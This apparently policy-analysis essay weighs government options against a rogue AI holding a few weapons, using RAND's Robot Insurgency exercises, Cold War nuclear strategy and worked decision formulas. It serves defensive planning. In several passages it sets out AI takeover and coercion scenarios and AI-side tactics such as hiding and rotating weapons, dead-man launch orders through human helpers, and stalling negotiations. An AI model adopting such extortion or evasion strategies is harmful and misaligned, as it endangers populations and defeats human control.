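*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models what would happen to corn, rice, soybean and wheat yields if the whole world lost its electricity and industry. In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, and by 35 to 48% once farmers had used up their stocks of fuel, fertilizer and pesticide. In some of the most industrialized farming regions, the loss could reach 75%.

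The model estimates crop yields rather than deaths, and it leaves out the problem of getting food from farms to cities, which might kill more people than the poor harvests. Even so, a country like the United States, which uses much of its corn for animal feed and fuel, could lose half its harvest and still grow enough to keep most people alive. It seems plausible that a year without power would kill tens of millions of people. A death toll of ninety percent seems to rest on several worst-case assumptions at once, and EPRI's research suggests that a single burst wouldn't cause a nationwide blackout.

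### What officials would want to know

People asked to advise a president in such a crisis don't know these numbers either. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, called Robot Insurgency, that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the National Security Council for two hours. They first heard about a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The scenario involved no nuclear weapons.

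In every exercise, participants wanted to shut systems down but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to turn off only those, or what the social and economic effects would be. They asked for a list of infrastructure to unplug, a plan written in advance, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

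They also wanted a private channel to China, because they thought stopping a rogue AI would need Chinese help. If China had carried out the attack, they would have wanted military moves against it instead, and they saw no way to do both.

About two thirds of the 50 participants were analysts at RAND and elsewhere, so the results aren't a reliable guide to what serving officials would do. Some participants suggested that ordinary citizens might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that people might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

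### Earlier warnings about one's own weapons

The idea that a defense could destroy what it defends is much older than AI. In June 1955, NATO held an air exercise over Western Europe called Carte Blanche to practice fighting a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons. According to figures that reached the West German press, aircraft simulated dropping about 335 atomic bombs in a few days, 268 of them on West German territory. The estimated toll, not counting fallout, was 1.7 million Germans dead (1.5 million in some accounts) and 3.5 million wounded. NATO crews played both the attackers and the defenders, and the usual totals combine the two sides' bombs, but defending West Germany with nuclear weapons clearly meant exploding many of them there.

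The leak caused an uproar in West Germany, where the government was just beginning to rearm. NATO kept its plans for nuclear war in Europe anyway. Its governments accepted a strategy that would ruin an ally because they expected the threat to prevent a war, so that the bombs would never fall. A government retaliating against a rogue AI couldn't count on that, because the AI would already have used a weapon and might not respond to threats. The government would have to judge the strikes by what they would do when carried out. The West Germans also had no control over the weapons that would have killed them, and neither would a country that happened to host the AI's machines.

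The climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon went further in their 2012 article "Self-assured destruction", arguing that a large nuclear attack would ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back. Soot from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out and would block sunlight for years. In their models, 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities in India and Pakistan would produce about 5 million tonnes of soot and cool the planet by more than 1°C. In a 2022 paper, they and several others estimated that about 255 million people would be without food two years after such a war.

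Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise that far. In 2018, a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated a nuclear fire in an Atlanta suburb and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and Toon replied that a suburb has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that either side could be right, depending on how much fuel there was. In 2025, the US National Academies found large uncertainties about what would burn and how high the smoke would go.

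The climate effects of strikes on a rogue AI would depend more on how much material burned around the targets than on the number of weapons. Data centers on the edges of towns probably resemble Reisner's suburb more than central Karachi, and remote missile silos have little around them to burn. A HEMP weapon explodes too high to set cities on fire. Robock and Toon's argument would apply in full only if the government hit dozens of targets in dense cities. The government would then be worse off than in a war between states, where both sides need food. A darker, colder climate would starve people and cut the output of solar panels, but it would have little effect on an AI running on gas or nuclear power.

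### Which side would recover first

Whether a strike meets Vermeer's condition that it should hurt the AI more than it hurts people depends a good deal on how long each side takes to recover. A surviving copy of the AI can start again within minutes of getting power and suitable chips, and it needs only a couple of servers. Everyone needs water within days and food within weeks, and people also need working hospitals.

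How long people would wait for power depends heavily on whether equipment is damaged. Graham described the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, when the grid's protective circuits shut down the system before anything broke, and power came back within two days. Spain had restored about 99% of its supply by the morning after its blackout. But replacing a large transformer takes 12 to 24 months if it is made in the United States and nearly three years if it is made abroad, according to the 2019 review of grid threats. Demand has risen since then, and in 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about two and a half years. In EPRI's worst case for one HEMP, 49 large transformers were at risk.

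If power is switched off by order, engineers may be able to restore it the next morning, but a surviving copy of the AI could then be running within hours. Destroying transformers would keep the AI's machines off for longer, but hospitals would also lose power for longer. Operators could avoid this tradeoff by restoring power to water pumps, hospitals and food warehouses first, and keeping large computing sites off until inspectors have checked them. They would have to prepare for this in advance, because many computing sites share power lines with homes.

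Over several years, the comparison is less favorable to the AI. It can restart quickly, but without its own robots and factories, it can grow only as fast as people make chips and repair power stations. A ruined economy would leave it with a shrinking stock of old hardware, while people could live without advanced chips, as they did until recently. An AI planning years ahead would therefore lose a lot from a long blackout, though one that only wanted to win a standoff this week would lose very little.

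### Hardening civilian systems first

Gruetzemacher mainly recommends preparing in advance. Part of the preparation is to keep shutdowns possible where they might otherwise become impossible, even if they would still be damaging. Power plants, for example, could have physical shutdown switches that no cyberattack can bypass, and restarting them could require two people on site. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received new authorization from equipment that people control. The rest is to help people survive a shutdown, through plans and supplies for food, medicine and emergency power. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their work.

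If a country could survive a shutdown more easily, its threat to order one would also be more believable, because in Thompson's model, whether humans carry out a threat depends on how much doing so would hurt them. Suppose a national shutdown would do 100 units of harm to the country and prevent 70 units of future harm. The government wouldn't order it, so the AI could ignore the threat. If backup power and stored food cut the harm to 50, the government would go ahead, and the AI would have to take the threat seriously even though the country had acquired no new weapons.

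But a 50% chance that a copy survives would double the expected harm back to 100, and the threat would again not be credible. Hardening therefore works best together with better ways of finding copies.

Some of the preparation looks cheap. Using the congressional commission's figures, the 2019 review estimated that protecting the American grid against electromagnetic pulses and solar storms would cost $3.8 billion, less than a twentieth of the lowest estimate of the Texas blackout's cost. Most of that money would go on surge protection, which would not help a hospital during a blackout the government had ordered. The figure is also old, and a full program of food stores and backup systems would cost far more.

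Spare cables and large fuel tanks could also protect the AI, as the UAE's hardened data centers might. The preparations would therefore have to favor things that people need and computers don't, such as food, clean water, paper records, cash and hand-operated pumps. Hospitals are harder to prepare without helping the AI, because their generators can also run servers. To keep the AI out of a hospital, someone would have to make sure that no machine in the building could run it, or that none had a connection to the outside.

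A hostile AI might also see the preparations as a reason to strike before they were finished. Cold War strategists had the same worry about fallout shelters, because a country that could protect its people might look as if it was getting ready to attack. Building up stocks over many years, to prepare for storms and ordinary blackouts, would give an AI less reason to strike early than a rushed program begun after the first warning signs.

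## Holding back because the AI has more weapons

The government in the invented case has lost one city and could lose several more. Even if it could strike without harming its own hospitals or power supply, a failed strike might lead the AI to fire the rest of its reserve. American strategists worried about a similar problem during the Cold War. In the RAND paper *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, Stewart (1967) observed that the United States needed military force to deter the Soviet Union, but that the human toll of using it at a high level was great enough to rule it out, and asked what would then happen to deterrence.

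### Why unused weapons give bargaining power

The classic account, Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or stops something regardless of what the opponent wants, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. The power to hurt works only by changing someone's decision, so the victim must have something to lose, expect more violence, and believe that complying will prevent it. Schelling therefore calls the power to hurt "most successful when held in reserve".

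One of Schelling's examples is the American war with Mexico. In 1847, the Americans shelled the port of Veracruz, and after 48 hours foreign consuls asked for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. The American general refused, hoping their suffering would help bring about a surrender. Later that year the Americans captured Mexico City and traded it, mostly intact, for what they wanted from the war. Schelling thinks that after Veracruz they did not need to spell out what they could do to the capital. In the invented case, the city the AI has already destroyed corresponds to Veracruz, and every other city corresponds to the capital.

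Schelling also notes that a threat of damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". A driver who tries to force his way through an intersection is counting on the other driver to value his car and his limbs. A rogue AI can threaten a government in this way, but the government may not know whether the AI values anything that it could threaten in return.

### Nitze's scenario and Jervis's reply

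Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, gave the best-known description of an attacker that strikes once and uses the rest of its arsenal to prevent a reply. He called his 1976 article on the subject "Deterring Our Deterrent". *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, lays out the steps:

1. The Soviet Union destroys American land-based missiles in a strike that limits civilian deaths, and tells the president to surrender.
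2. The president still has submarines and bombers that could attack Soviet cities, but the people there have already evacuated or taken shelter.
3. The Soviet Union has kept enough missiles to destroy American cities if the president does attack.
4. The president surrenders, which saves about 100 million American lives.

Nitze worried less about the attack itself than about how Soviet leaders would behave if they thought it could work. He expected them to take more risks in every crisis, because any president would see the same four steps and back down. In April 1976 he told a hearing of the Joint Committee on Defense Production, published as *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), that the unprotected American population was a hostage that could deter retaliation. That July he told Jimmy Carter, then running for president, that by the mid-1980s an American counterattack might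 kill only 4.5% of the Soviet population. Other advisers there objected that this was a worst case, based on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting.

In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), the political scientist Robert Jervis replied that no sensible attacker could count on such restraint. Even a strike on missile silos would kill unprecedented numbers of civilians, and the survivors' government might well hit back at cities whatever it had said beforehand. Soviet leaders would have to be "desperate or willing to run terribly high risks" to attack on the assumption that their own cities would be spared.

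Jervis added that the United States could choose not to respond. The attack would have left it able to destroy Soviet cities later, so the Soviet Union would have gained nothing unless Americans behaved as if they had lost. He thought the outcome of a crisis depended on which side was willing to run more risk, and that more missiles couldn't make up for being less willing. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue against a new generation of strategists who want a larger or better arsenal to coerce rivals. Superiority also wouldn't help a government with thousands of warheads against an AI with ten, since most of the government's warheads would have nothing to hit.

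Jervis also disliked the word "self-deterrence". He said that fear of Soviet retaliation held the United States back, which is ordinary deterrence by an opponent. Self-deterrence is worth distinguishing from this in the AI case, because a government that fears the blackout or fallout from its own strike would hold back even if the AI had no weapons left.

### When only one side has cities

Jervis's reply to Nitze depends on the attacker fearing for its own cities. A rogue AI would have no cities to lose, so it could strike first without relying on anyone's restraint. In Nitze's scenario, Soviet leaders had to evacuate millions of people to get an advantage that the AI would have from the start. Holding fire would also be a weaker response than Jervis intended, because a government may have no equivalent threat against an AI to keep for later.

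But the AI's reserve is tiny by Cold War standards, so attacking it could be worthwhile. Jervis argued that destroying an enemy's weapons brings almost no benefit until nearly all of them are gone, because until then the enemy can do nearly as much damage as before. That was true of the Soviet Union, which would have had hundreds of warheads left after losing 90% of them. An AI with ten weapons would have one left after the same percentage loss. If each weapon can destroy one city, each one the government destroys saves roughly one city.

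The asymmetry also affects limited strikes. Powell's 1990 book chapter *The strategy of limited retaliation* compares two theories of how limited strikes could make nuclear threats believable. Both offer a range of options between doing too much and doing too little. In the first, which Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance, each step raises the risk that the crisis will get out of control, and the side that tolerates less risk gives in. In the second, limited retaliation, a state stays in control and inflicts a little damage to show that it is willing to inflict more.

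Limited retaliation can favor a side that has no cities to lose. To use invented numbers, suppose each side values what they are fighting over at 5 and loses 1 in each round of strikes. Neither would want to fight more than five rounds, and either might quit sooner if it thought the other was more determined. Now suppose that in each round the humans lose a city worth 5, while the AI loses only 0.1 because it can replace the data center that was destroyed. The AI would then be willing to fight for up to 50 rounds, and the humans for only one. The first theory holds up slightly better, because an AI might fear an uncontrolled war if it thought the war could destroy all its hardware and it cared about that loss.

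Boyd (2016) quotes McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, who believed that leaders would see any decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as "a catastrophic blunder". By that standard, a government would not strike if the AI had even one weapon left. But Bundy was comparing war with peace. After the AI has attacked, holding back might also lead to the loss of a city, so the government has to choose between two dangerous options.

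### A rule for deciding whether to strike

The rule below is an illustration, not something from the literature. It measures everything in deaths and uses five quantities:

- L is the number of people who would die if the AI fired its whole reserve.
- q is the chance that it will do so if the government holds back.
- D is the cost of any concessions the government makes while holding back.
- C is the damage that the government's own strike would do to its own side.
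- p is the chance that the strike stops all further launches. If it fails, the AI fires everything.

Holding back costs q × L + D on average, and striking costs C + (1 − p) × L. Striking is better when its cost is lower, which means that

p > 1 − q + (C − D) / L.

Suppose that L is 10 million deaths, C is 2 million, D is zero and q is 0.3. Then p must be above 0.7 + 0.2, or 0.9. If q is only 0.1, p would have to be above 1.1, which is impossible. In that case, even a perfect strike would kill 2 million people, while holding back would lead to 1 million deaths on average.

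The result depends heavily on C. If the government could use engineers, soldiers or a few conventional missiles and lose only 100,000 people, the required chances would be much lower.

| Chance that the AI fires if the government holds back | Required p if the strike kills 2 million | Required p if the strike kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No strike is worth it | 91% |
| 30% | 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 70% | 51% |

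A 90% chance of stopping every launch is very hard to achieve. With ten weapons and independent strikes, it requires about a 99% chance of destroying each one. But the rule so far treats one surviving weapon as if it were ten. Suppose instead that the strike destroys a fraction k of the weapons and the AI fires only the survivors. The strike then costs C + (1 − k) × L, and the same algebra gives

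k > 1 − q + (C − D) / L.

With the original numbers, the government now needs to destroy just over 90% of the weapons on average. If it had a 92% chance of destroying each one, it would pass this test, because the strike would lead to 2.8 million deaths on average and holding back would lead to 3 million. It would fail the first test badly, because its chance of destroying all ten would be only 43%.

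The second test is more realistic, but it assumes that every weapon would kill the same number of people. An AI with one weapon left could aim it at the largest city. If that killed 3 million people, a strike that destroyed nine weapons out of ten would lead to 5 million deaths in total, and holding back would have been better. Leaders may also refuse to compare averages. Many would find it harder to order a strike that was certain to kill 2 million people than to accept a 30% chance that an enemy would kill 10 million, even though accepting that risk would lead to more deaths on average.

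### Not knowing how many weapons are left

After the United States destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, Japan's leaders had to guess how many more atomic bombs it had. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, argued that the Americans couldn't have enough radioactive material for many more. On August 9, the day of the attack on Nagasaki, the army minister, Korechika Anami, told the cabinet that the Americans might have a hundred bombs and that Tokyo might be next. Marcus McDilda, a captured American fighter pilot who knew nothing about the bomb, had made up that number under interrogation.

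The United States had no third bomb ready. The head of the bomb project expected one about August 17 or 18, and the factories could then supply roughly three a month. Toyoda's estimate of the stockpile was therefore closer, although his argument was much less reassuring after Nagasaki. Anami had reported the larger number but still wanted to fight on. Historians still disagree about how far the bombs caused the surrender, because the Soviet Union had also just declared war. But these two men's estimates don't seem to have decided which policy they supported.

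Under the rule, doubt about the AI's reserve can be a reason not to order a strike that would kill many people. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have ten weapons or none, and q is the chance that it fires whatever it has. The average loss if it fires drops to 5 million lives, so with q at 0.3, holding back leads to 1.5 million deaths on average. A strike that kills 2 million people is worse than that even if it always works. Doubt also weakens the case for concessions, because half the time the government would be making them to avoid an attack that the AI couldn't carry out.

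The AI would want to remove any doubt that it has more weapons, but proving it has drawbacks. Another explosion would show that it had at least one more weapon, but would use that weapon up. Releasing photographs or serial numbers could help investigators work out where a weapon came from and who had been near it. If the AI stayed silent, its weapons would be better hidden, but the government might think it was bluffing.

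Nitze recommended building many cheap shelters for American missiles and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random. An AI could also do this, for example by rotating ten weapons among a hundred garages and warehouses. If a strike on ten sites kills 2 million people, a strike on a hundred similar sites might kill 20 million, which is more than the ten weapons themselves would kill.

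### Reasons for the AI to keep its weapons

In a preface written some forty years after his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling hoped that terrorists with a nuclear weapon would be clever enough to see that it was more useful for influence than for destruction. An AI that is making demands has the same reason for restraint. Once it has fired all its weapons, it can no longer threaten anyone or deter the governments hunting it. If it still needs people to make chips and run power stations, it would also be killing people it depends on. This suggests that q may be fairly low while the AI thinks it can get something by waiting.

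The same reasoning casts doubt on the assumption that the AI would fire all its survivors after a failed strike. Schelling describes revenge as one of the few satisfactions of war, but an AI might have no taste for it, and its last weapon would be more useful as a threat. Suppose that the AI is no more likely to fire after the strike than before it, so that q also applies to the survivors. Striking is then better if

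k > C / (q × L),

with no concessions on either side. With q at 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the government needs to destroy only about 67% of the weapons. But an AI that expects a second strike may decide to use its remaining weapons before it loses them, which would push the requirement back toward 90%.

The standing launch orders described earlier would commit the AI to a response that it might have no reason to carry out after the government struck.

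But such orders would be dangerous for the AI too. Suppose it tells its helpers to launch if they hear nothing for 24 hours, and there is a 1% chance each month that an ordinary fault will cut them off for that long. The chance of an accidental launch within a year is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%.

Such an accident would waste weapons the AI wanted to keep and probably end any negotiations. A longer delay could reduce the risk, but it would also give the government more time to find the weapons after attacking the AI's machines. With a three-day delay, the government would have three days to find them after striking the data centers, and p would be the chance that it found them in time. The helpers might also refuse to launch, particularly if they believed the AI no longer existed and couldn't punish them.

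If there are standing orders, q can't be zero even if the AI sincerely wants to avoid another attack, because a fault as minor as a failed router could trigger them. A government that believes such orders exist therefore has a reason to look for the weapons quickly.

### The case against restraint

A government that gives in once may face a larger demand the next month. Suppose q is only 10% but applies to each year the AI keeps its weapons. Over five years, the chance that the AI fires its reserve is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With L and C as before, no strike is worth it over one year, but over five years a strike is worth it if p is above 79%. Counting the concessions the government would make each year would lower that threshold further.

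Goldstein gives a more general reason why deals with an AI might not last. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. A side with a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the prize can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of it, so it should accept any settlement that gives it more. If the AI then becomes more capable and the humans' chance of winning falls to 25%, they can expect only 20% from a war, and the AI can insist on a new settlement. Humans who see this coming have a reason to fight while their odds are better. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a country striking a rival to stop it from becoming stronger.

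Some concessions also directly strengthen the AI. Goldstein compares them to the Golan Heights, which Israel and its neighbors found hard to bargain over because whoever held the high ground would have an advantage in the next war. Chips or permission to improve itself would give an AI a similar advantage, as would money if the AI could spend it on computers or helpers. A promise not to attack for a week would give the AI much less, although it could use the time to move its weapons.

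The AI could add to its reserve while the government waits. Suppose the government can destroy 95% of the AI's weapons. A strike against ten weapons then leads to 2.5 million deaths on average, including the 2 million people the strike itself kills. If the AI doubles its reserve to 20 before the government acts, the average rises to 3 million. Waiting can still be worthwhile if the government gets better at finding weapons in the meantime. If it could destroy 99% of the 20, the average would fall to 2.2 million.

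These arguments are strong against repeated concessions to an AI, but weaker against a single compromise. In an article on the political effects of nuclear weapons, Jervis points out that the more we learn about the Cuban missile crisis, the more it looks like a compromise and the less it looks like an American victory. To avoid using force, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviets did not respond with a flood of new demands, and the two countries signed a nuclear test ban the next year. But an AI might differ from Soviet leaders, who had cities of their own to protect and couldn't become several times more powerful in a few months.

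An AI might also have reasons to keep its side of a deal. If it won one concession and immediately demanded another, the government would learn that conceding was useless. An AI planning to bargain for years would therefore want a reputation for stopping when it said it would. This would not matter to an AI that needed only one concession.

Refusing the demands and holding fire is a third choice, but it may raise the chance of another attack. Suppose this chance, q, is 30% if the government refuses and 10% if it agrees. If another attack would kill 10 million people (L), agreeing saves 2 million lives on average, so it is worth doing only if the concessions would do less harm than losing 2 million lives.

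### Committing in advance

*Escaping Paralysis* (2024) considers nuclear states that avoid even small conflicts with nuclear rivals for fear of a nuclear reply. It lists four ways to overcome this fear: nuclear punishment of what the enemy values, a conventional response that leaves the enemy to decide whether to escalate further, the ability to limit damage in a nuclear war, and tit-for-tat. Nuclear punishment and tit-for-tat work poorly against an opponent with no cities. A conventional response and damage limitation remain possible, and both would be easier if the government had decided on them before the crisis.

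Some threats are believable with little preparation. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had first recalculated whether it was the right policy. People expect countries to defend their homelands. A threat to strike back at whoever destroyed a city is almost as believable, and anger would make it more so. But a government that had worked through the rule above might decide not to carry out the threat, and the AI could follow the same reasoning.

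A government could make its retaliatory strike hard to cancel, for instance by ordering officers to attack as soon as they had identified the AI. Whether this is wise depends on how the AI would respond. Suppose that the first attack kills 1 million people, and that an average of 3 million more die if the government holds back, or 4 million more if it carries out a committed strike. If an AI has a 10% chance of attacking a government without a commitment, the expected loss is 0.1 × 4 million, or 400,000 lives. If the commitment halves that chance, the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 5 million, or 250,000. If the AI ignores the commitment, the chance stays at 10% and the expected loss rises to 500,000.

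A safer commitment is to refuse payment, as some governments do with kidnappers. If the AI believed that no government would ever pay, it would have less reason to seize a weapon for extortion, though it might still want one for protection.

### Graduated strikes

Graduated strikes start small and give the opponent a chance to stop. Jervis would have kept a limited ability to make what he called demonstration attacks. These need few weapons because they aim to show resolve rather than disarm the opponent. They hurt the opponent a little, show that the attacker will accept harm in return, and raise the risk of uncontrolled war. He wanted them only for the most desperate emergencies, because talking about them too much could make leaders think a nuclear war would be manageable.

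*The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a set of essays on Jervis's work, describes how the Soviet Union might answer an American demonstration strike with one of its own, or mistake it for the start of a general war and fire all its weapons before it lost the chance. An AI could make the same mistake, and its fear of losing its weapons would be reasonable if the government was hitting them a few at a time.

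If the government attacks the ten weapons in five rounds of two, destroys its targets every time, and runs a 10% risk after each of the first four rounds that the AI will fire the rest, it has only a 0.9^4, or 66%, chance of destroying all ten before the AI fires. A graduated approach is safer if it starts with something the AI can do without, such as its bank accounts or some rented servers, and if the government can hit all the known weapons together when this fails.

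### Evacuation and missile defense

Nitze proposed solving the hostage problem by protecting civilians. He cited the American survey of bombing in the Pacific war, which estimated that evacuation, shelters and warnings could cut civilian casualties to a twentieth of what they would otherwise be. People in Hiroshima had no air-raid warning and few went to shelters, but most of those who did survived, even directly below the explosion. The atomic bombs used in that war were much smaller than many modern weapons. Nitze also admitted that for 30 years Americans had not supported a serious civil defense program.

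If evacuation cut L from 10 million to 500,000, the AI would have far less to bargain with. Holding back at a 30% risk would mean 150,000 expected deaths instead of 3 million, and a strike that killed 2 million of the government's own people would make no sense. If evacuation also cut C to a twentieth, p would again have to be above 90%, but with far fewer lives at stake. Evacuation is therefore useful whether or not the government intends to strike, though moving tens of millions of people would kill some of them. The AI would also notice the evacuation, and might attack before the cities were empty or target the places where people had gone.

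Missile defense has a similar effect. Firing four of the interceptors described earlier at each missile leaves about a 4% chance that it gets through. The 44 American interceptors would be enough to fire four at each of the ten missiles, even without a strike, and would reduce the average loss from 10 million to about 400,000. The earlier caveats still apply, but a government that knew its interceptors could stop every kind of weapon the AI had would have good reason to wait.

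### Bargaining while preparing to disarm the AI

A government can also negotiate while it looks for the weapons, and strike only if it finds enough of them. Suppose that today it could destroy 80% of the ten weapons. With C at 2 million, an immediate strike would cost 4 million lives on average, while holding back indefinitely at a 30% risk would cost 3 million. Now suppose that a week of searching would raise k to 95%, with a 5% chance that the AI fires everything during that week. The expected cost is

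0.05 × 10 million + 0.95 × 2.5 million ≈ 2.9 million,

which is slightly better than either alternative. If the risk during the week were 10%, the cost would rise to 3.25 million, and the government would do better to hold back.

The purpose of the talks would therefore be to keep the risk low while investigators work. Small concessions might be worth making for this reason alone, especially if they require contact with the AI's helpers. Whoever collects a payment or receives a shipment might know where a weapon is or want to change sides.

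An AI would probably suspect that the government was using the talks this way. It could set short deadlines, keep moving its weapons, or demand that the search stop. The government couldn't easily prove that it had stopped searching, just as the AI couldn't easily prove that it had revealed all its weapons. The AI might best protect itself by offering terms that the government would prefer to a strike even after finding most of the reserve.
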